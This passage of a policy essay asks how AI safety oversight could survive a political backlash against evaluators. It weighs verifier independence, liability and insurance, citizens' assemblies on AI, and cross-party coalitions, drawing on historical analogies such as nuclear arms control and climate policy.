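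The main weakness is that a verifier depends on the companies it judges. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Weil expects AI developers to shop for lenient verifiers in the same way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports this concern. Factories there hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

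For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it shows that outside auditing can work when the company neither picks the auditor nor pays it directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, which could similarly separate them from the companies they evaluate.

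A backlash could reach verifiers through whoever grants their licences. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have a new official appointed by the commerce secretary license them, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The federal testing centre is also in the Commerce Department, so one hostile secretary could weaken both. State licences depend on different officials, which is an argument for letting states continue to issue them.

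Officials still want outside checks despite the attacks on evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But a developer with less than a month to find an auditor has little reason to look for a strict one.

### How distrust of experts could reach courts and insurers

| Decision | Experts it relies on | Overlap with today's AI evaluators |
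|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI system caused a harm | Security investigators, doctors, engineers who read the system's logs | Small |
| Whether the developer was careless | Specialists who compare its conduct with normal practice | Large |
| What premium to charge | Actuaries, who would use test results | Large |
| Which verifiers to license | Specialists who advise officials | Almost complete |

In a negligence case, the victim's first problem is getting expert testimony admitted. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. AI evaluators would struggle to give an error rate, because nobody knows how often their tests miss a dangerous ability. A successful campaign against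 the evaluators would also give defence lawyers plenty of quotations showing that the evaluators' methods are disputed.

Even if the judge admits expert evidence, the jury may not believe it. The two sides usually call rival experts, but the victim has the burden of proof, so a juror who believes neither expert should find for the developer. General distrust of experts would therefore weaken liability even if the law stayed the same. Some jurors might distrust only the company's experts, and then a careful developer could lose. In the 1990s, American juries awarded large sums to women who blamed silicone breast implants for diseases throughout the body. One manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy in 1995, four years before a review by the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence of a link.

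Negligence lawsuits would also lose force if developers dropped their safety frameworks during a backlash. Courts often judge whether a company met the standard of care partly by what similar companies do, so a developer without a framework could argue that it was following normal practice.

Legal rules can reduce courts' need for experts. The legal scholar Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether anyone was careless. From this month, a new EU product-liability directive covers software and lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, according to its text on congress.wiki, requires most people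 who allege a defective design to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable, safer one. Few could prove that without an AI specialist.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who favours a federal moratorium on state AI rules, objects more broadly that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently. The Institute for Law & AI replies that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation. That reply is fair, but courts would still need technical advice.

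Insurers are probably the best protected from public distrust. They care whether a test predicts claims, whatever voters think of the tester, and they can use its results without announcing it. But Weil argues for insurers on the grounds that they could hire the same specialists as a verifier and would draw on outside evaluators to set their prices. If those evaluators lost their funding or their access to models in a backlash, insurers would lose the information too. In the common-shock model, liability and insurance would be less likely to collapse in a backlash year than voluntary testing, but they would not be independent of it.

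### Harms too large to pay for or never traced

A company can't pay more than it owns, and it pays nothing if nobody can prove that it was responsible. The amount a developer can expect to pay for a possible accident is roughly

p × t × min(H, W)

where p is the chance of the accident, t is the chance that the victims trace it to the developer and win, H is the harm and W is everything the developer and its insurers can pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic did the same damage, that W is $1 trillion, and that t is one half. A precaution that removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of this disaster would be worth $16 billion to the country, but would save the developer only about $500 million in expected damages. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on it, beyond concern for its reputation.

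Tracing the harm to a developer could be even harder than paying for it. The makers of a biological weapon would be unlikely to keep a record of which model had helped them, and they might have used several. Even with a complete record, a court may treat the criminals' decision as breaking the chain of causation between the developer and the victims, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. It recommends strict liability for developers, and for some companies that deploy AI, when attackers use their systems against critical infrastructure or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

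The nuclear industry's approach partly addresses the problem of size. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy as much private insurance as they can, and all of them must contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. Reddy argues that this gave every operator a reason to worry about its rivals, and partly explains why they set up their own safety body. Weil suggests similar shared liability for frontier developers. This would raise W, but probably not to $16 trillion. The American government's backstop for terrorism insurance, another of Weil's models, limits total payouts to $100 billion a year.

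Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the disaster that almost happened. A developer could then be made to pay for recklessness while it still had the money and the courts still functioned. But the jury would need estimates of how likely the disaster had been and how bad it would have been. Because no such disaster has ever happened, this remedy would depend on AI safety experts more than an ordinary lawsuit does.

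Weil concedes that, for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, since such a catastrophe would bankrupt it regardless. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments and would keep some public oversight of these risks.

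## Alternatives backed by citizens and cross-party coalitions

Courts and insurers would still need AI specialists to tell them how dangerous a model was, and neither gives the public a say in the rules. Some critics of expert bodies accept that the experts are competent but deny that anyone gave them the right to decide. Citizens could answer that objection by helping to make the decision, or by supporting it through organisations they already trust, such as unions and churches.

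### How a mini-public works

A mini-public, often called a citizens' assembly, is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers invite a random sample of the population, then draw members from those who accept, balancing traits such as age and gender so that the group resembles the country.

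EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the centre, part of a Swiss university, used this method in November 2025. It wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered its questionnaire, 177 volunteered to attend for four days. The organisers adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet targets for age, sex, education and political views, then drew 40 members. The members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. By the end they had chosen five issues and written 20 proposals.

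A lottery makes it hard for a politician or donor to pack the membership the way a health secretary can pack a vaccine committee. But only 2.5 percent of the people invited volunteered. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents, and fewer of them were strongly right-wing (7 percent against 11 percent). The weighted draw partly corrected both differences, but it couldn't correct for traits that nobody measured. People who distrust universities, whom an expert body most needs to win over, probably ignored the invitation.

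### Whether everyone else accepts the result

A citizens' assembly can protect a safety measure only if the millions who did not attend accept its advice. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested this by asking 1,309 Irish adults to imagine that Ireland was deciding whether to pay every adult €200 a week. Participants said whether they liked the idea, then read that the final decision had gone against them. The researchers gave everyone an unwelcome decision because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision however it is made. In some versions, a citizens' assembly had made a recommendation, which parliament or the voters then followed or overruled.

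| Change on a 0–10 scale | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice was followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice was overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of a parliamentary vote | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The gains came mainly from people who distrust politicians, which is encouraging because a populist backlash would draw its support from the same group. But a referendum produced larger gains than an assembly, even one whose advice was followed, perhaps because everyone can vote in a referendum.

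Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, had a less hopeful result. They gave 3,102 Belgians made-up news stories about a regional government choosing transport projects. When the government followed a citizens' assembly's advice, fairness ratings were 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale than when it decided without an assembly. When it ignored the advice, they were lower by the same amount. Following one of the assembly's two recommendations also left support slightly lower than having no assembly, although they treat that result as exploratory. If it holds up, it matters because governments often follow only part of the advice. They cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, in which about half had some of their recommendations carried out, four in ten had all of them and one in ten had none.

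The two experiments gave different results on whether ignoring an assembly's advice does harm. Irish respondents may have been more forgiving because real assemblies had helped bring about same-sex marriage and legal abortion in Ireland. In both experiments, most of the benefit depended on politicians following the advice.

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France convened 150 citizens chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". According to a count that Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53 percent of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise altered another 37 percent. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

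Making an assembly's decisions binding would prevent this, but most people don't want that. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) surveyed people in the United States, Ireland and Finland, and in all three countries they liked mini-publics as advisers but were very reluctant to give them power. So a mini-public has the same weakness as a scientific panel, because its advice has no effect until an official with power acts on it.

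Acceptance also depends on who an assembly's members are. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) cites research in which people who saw the members as "people like me" were more willing to accept the outcome. Experiments have found that an unbalanced membership can reduce legitimacy, though not always. An opponent could therefore seriously weaken the legitimacy of an assembly on AI by showing that it had too few conservatives.

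### What citizens have said about AI

AI companies ran some of the first exercises. In October 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting list overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained a small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. The lasting effect was modest. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models.

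OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, announced in May 2023, gave ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. One suggested question was how an assistant should handle disputed viewpoints. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that opinions could change from day to day and that agreement between polarised groups was hard to find. In 2025 it compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people and changed some of the rules. Both companies chose the subjects of their exercises and kept the final say.

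Universities and governments have since run their own exercises. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes a county assembly near Seattle that met over three weekends. *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, reports on a youth assembly held in four Canadian cities. California invited comments from across the state and published a summary in October, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026).

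| Exercise | Who took part | Some of what they asked for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland | 40 people chosen by lot | A federal AI office, long-term research funding, labels for human-made work | Mainly politicians, who had not commissioned it |
| Snohomish County | 29 people chosen by lot (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says 40) | Human control of final decisions, disclosure of AI-written replies, an oversight board | The county council, which promised to consider the proposals |
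| Canada | 100 people aged 17 to 23 | An independent enforcement body, content labels, standard age checks | Mainly Parliament |
| California | Any resident who wished to | Liability for harm, protection from AI's demand for resources, rules on safe use | The governor and legislature |

Participants in the California exercise were self-selected, so it was not a mini-public. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026) says a smaller, representative group was to meet in a later phase.

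High voting thresholds made the members look more united than they were. A proposal needed 80 percent support to pass in Snohomish and 90 percent in Canada, which favours ideas that few people oppose. In Snohomish, a proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79 percent. It was much debated and addressed one of the AI questions that matter most to workers.

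None of the main demands in the table concerns testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. But three of the four groups wanted a new public body, and Snohomish's members wanted independent technical experts on theirs. They apparently wanted to use experts but set the experts' goals themselves. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts put them into practice. It would be harder to claim that nobody had asked for a testing body created this way, though a minister could still cut its budget.

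Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global citizens' assembly. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which countries and companies would prefer to slow down together but each has to believe that its rivals will do so too. That takes both verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators engaged by the companies could do some of the verifying, but Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators could reassure a rival government. A global assembly might be a more credible witness, but it would still have to rely on somebody's inspection of the models, so a successful political attack on the inspectors would leave it with little to report.

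### Coalitions with reasons of their own

Unions, churches, parents' groups and conservative organisations can support AI rules without much trust in AI experts. Their members trust them for other reasons, so a scandal at an evaluator would do little damage to their authority. In the common-shock model, their support would be much closer to independent than another research institute's.

The clearest example is the coalition that formed in 2025 against a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors, the AFL-CIO union federation and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children and about her state's musicians, whose voices state law protects from AI imitation. On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Discrediting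 the people who test frontier models would hardly have changed that result. But the vote didn't stop Trump from challenging state laws by executive order in December.

Unions can sometimes win rules without legislation. Hollywood actors had the authority to demand limits on digital replicas because they could stop work. They went on strike for 118 days in 2023, and their contract now requires studios to get an actor's consent before creating a replica.

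Religious leaders and conservatives have also joined warnings about more extreme risks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The signatories included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the Democratic foreign policy adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Critics would struggle to portray Bannon as an effective altruist, but they could still attack the organiser over its link to Jaan Tallinn. The proposal would also still rely partly on experts, since lifting the prohibition would require broad scientific agreement on safety.

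These groups mostly want protection from harms their members can see. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people show up to protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A protest in San Francisco this March that focused on the AI race itself drew at most a couple of hundred people. So a coalition may be strong enough to pass a law but have little interest in its provisions on catastrophe.

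Leaders of a broad movement also can't control everyone in it. In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. The climate movement grew without much violence of this kind, but opponents could use one such attack to discredit peaceful groups that had never heard of the attacker.

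### The dispute over partisan allies

Supporters of AI safety disagree about whether to accept help from strongly partisan allies. Some fear that if the best-known advocates are on the left, Republicans will turn against the cause. According to Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that any popular movement, if badly run, could ruin what he considers the field's best assets, which are the credibility of its experts and vague public support for regulation.

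*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) makes the opposing case that a partisan who adopts a really popular cause gains support and does the cause no harm. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis under intense criticism from Democrats, because both policies were unpopular. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many right-wing users said they disliked him but he was right. These examples are hand-picked, and Trump's tariffs had also alarmed investors. They show that partisan pressure can make a president retreat on a policy, which is easier than preserving a safety institution through several changes of government.

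American climate policy gives reason to fear polarisation. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, campaigned for a limit on carbon emissions, but within a few years hardly any Republican in Congress would support one. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republican voters were partly reacting against prominent Democrats who had taken up the cause. Lobbying by fossil fuel companies probably contributed too. Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of the law's tax credits for clean energy, although Republican districts had received much of the investment.

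Nuclear arms control gives more support to garrison. In the early 1980s a mass movement called for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. Ten states held referendums on a freeze in 1982, and voters in nine approved it. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, and his Democratic opponent endorsed it in the 1984 election and lost badly. Yet in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Evidently, the freeze's association with Democrats hadn't turned Republicans against arms control. It is unclear how much the movement contributed to the treaty, because Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a deal.

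These cases differ in how urgently voters felt the danger. Nuclear war frightened many Americans in 1982, whereas climate change ranked low among their priorities and the proposed remedies could raise fuel bills. AI is becoming a higher priority for voters, but only about a fifth of Americans put it in their top five, so garrison's argument may be a year or two early.

In the survey experiments on COVID-19 policy, cross-party coalitions won wider support than politicians from either side did alone, which is another reason for caution about relying on partisan allies. Such allies are probably most useful for forcing a reluctant government to act, but a testing body that has to outlast several governments needs supporters in both parties from the start.

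### An attack on a participation programme

Programmes that involve the public can still be attacked. In September 2026, during the wider campaign against AI evaluators, the Foundation for Freedom Online cited OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme as part of an AI safety "blob". The foundation was targeting Aviv Ovadya, who had served on the committee that advised OpenAI on grant applications.

The complaint was about what Ovadya wrote in 2021, when Facebook was deciding what to do about Trump's suspended account. Ovadya suggested options such as delaying Trump's posts by seven days, having experts review them, or making readers answer comprehension questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. The Foundation for Freedom Online calls this a model of political censorship. But the foundation also describes the options as alternatives to simply restoring or banning the account,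 so some of them would have given Trump more access to Facebook than he had at the time. A conservative could still reasonably object to experts standing between a politician and his readers, and wonder how such an adviser would choose among grant applicants.

The attack ignored the participants' recommendations. Critics rarely need to discredit citizens chosen by lot, because every exercise also has organisers, funders and expert speakers they can attack instead. These people have real influence. In Snohomish, one member complained that the facilitators were dismissive whenever anyone raised AI's effect on the environment. The organisers eventually let a few members add their environmental proposals as an appendix. In Switzerland, an assembly organised by a university AI centre asked for long-term research funding. The members may have wanted this anyway, but a hostile newspaper could suggest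 that the centre had steered them towards it for its own benefit.

Like AI evaluation, public participation in AI is a small field. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run exercises for Meta and is helping California develop its programme. Tang, who wants the global assembly, is a fellow of the Collective Intelligence Project, which ran Anthropic's exercise. A scandal at either organisation could damage the reputations of several programmes at once. Governments could reduce this risk by using different organisers, publishing the list of speakers in advance and letting sceptics of AI regulation choose some of them.

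### Popular measures that do little

Leicht also worries that popular measures, such as bans on new data centres, often make poor policy. Some, like rules protecting children from harmful chatbots, are worthwhile whether or not they reduce catastrophic risk. But a popular rule can use up legislators' time, or reassure people about a danger it doesn't affect.

In the Snohomish assembly, for example, one group wanted the county to drop any AI tool that an audit showed to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time, while others preferred a limit of about 5 percent, according to KNKX. Either limit would be easy to explain to voters. But a 5 percent error rate might be tolerable in a tool that drafts routine emails and disastrous in one that helps handle emergency calls. For a frontier model, the average error rate would be almost no help in judging whether the model could help someone build a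 weapon.

A rough way to compare measures is to multiply each one's chance of surviving by how much it cuts the risk while it lasts. Suppose a popular rule is 95 percent likely to survive a backlash but cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by only 1 percent, for an expected reduction of just under 1 percent. Compulsory testing that cuts the risk by 10 percent but has only a 40 percent chance of surviving would have an expected reduction of 4 percent. If a coalition of unions and churches raised that chance to 60 percent, the expected reduction would rise to 6 percent. With these invented numbers, building popular support for a strong measure reduces the risk far more than replacing it with a weaker, more popular one.

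The nuclear freeze campaign followed roughly this course. Millions of people demanded that governments do something about nuclear weapons. Critics said a freeze would be hard to verify and would lock in a Soviet advantage in medium-range missiles. Specialists then worked out the 1987 treaty, which instead eliminated those missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases to check.
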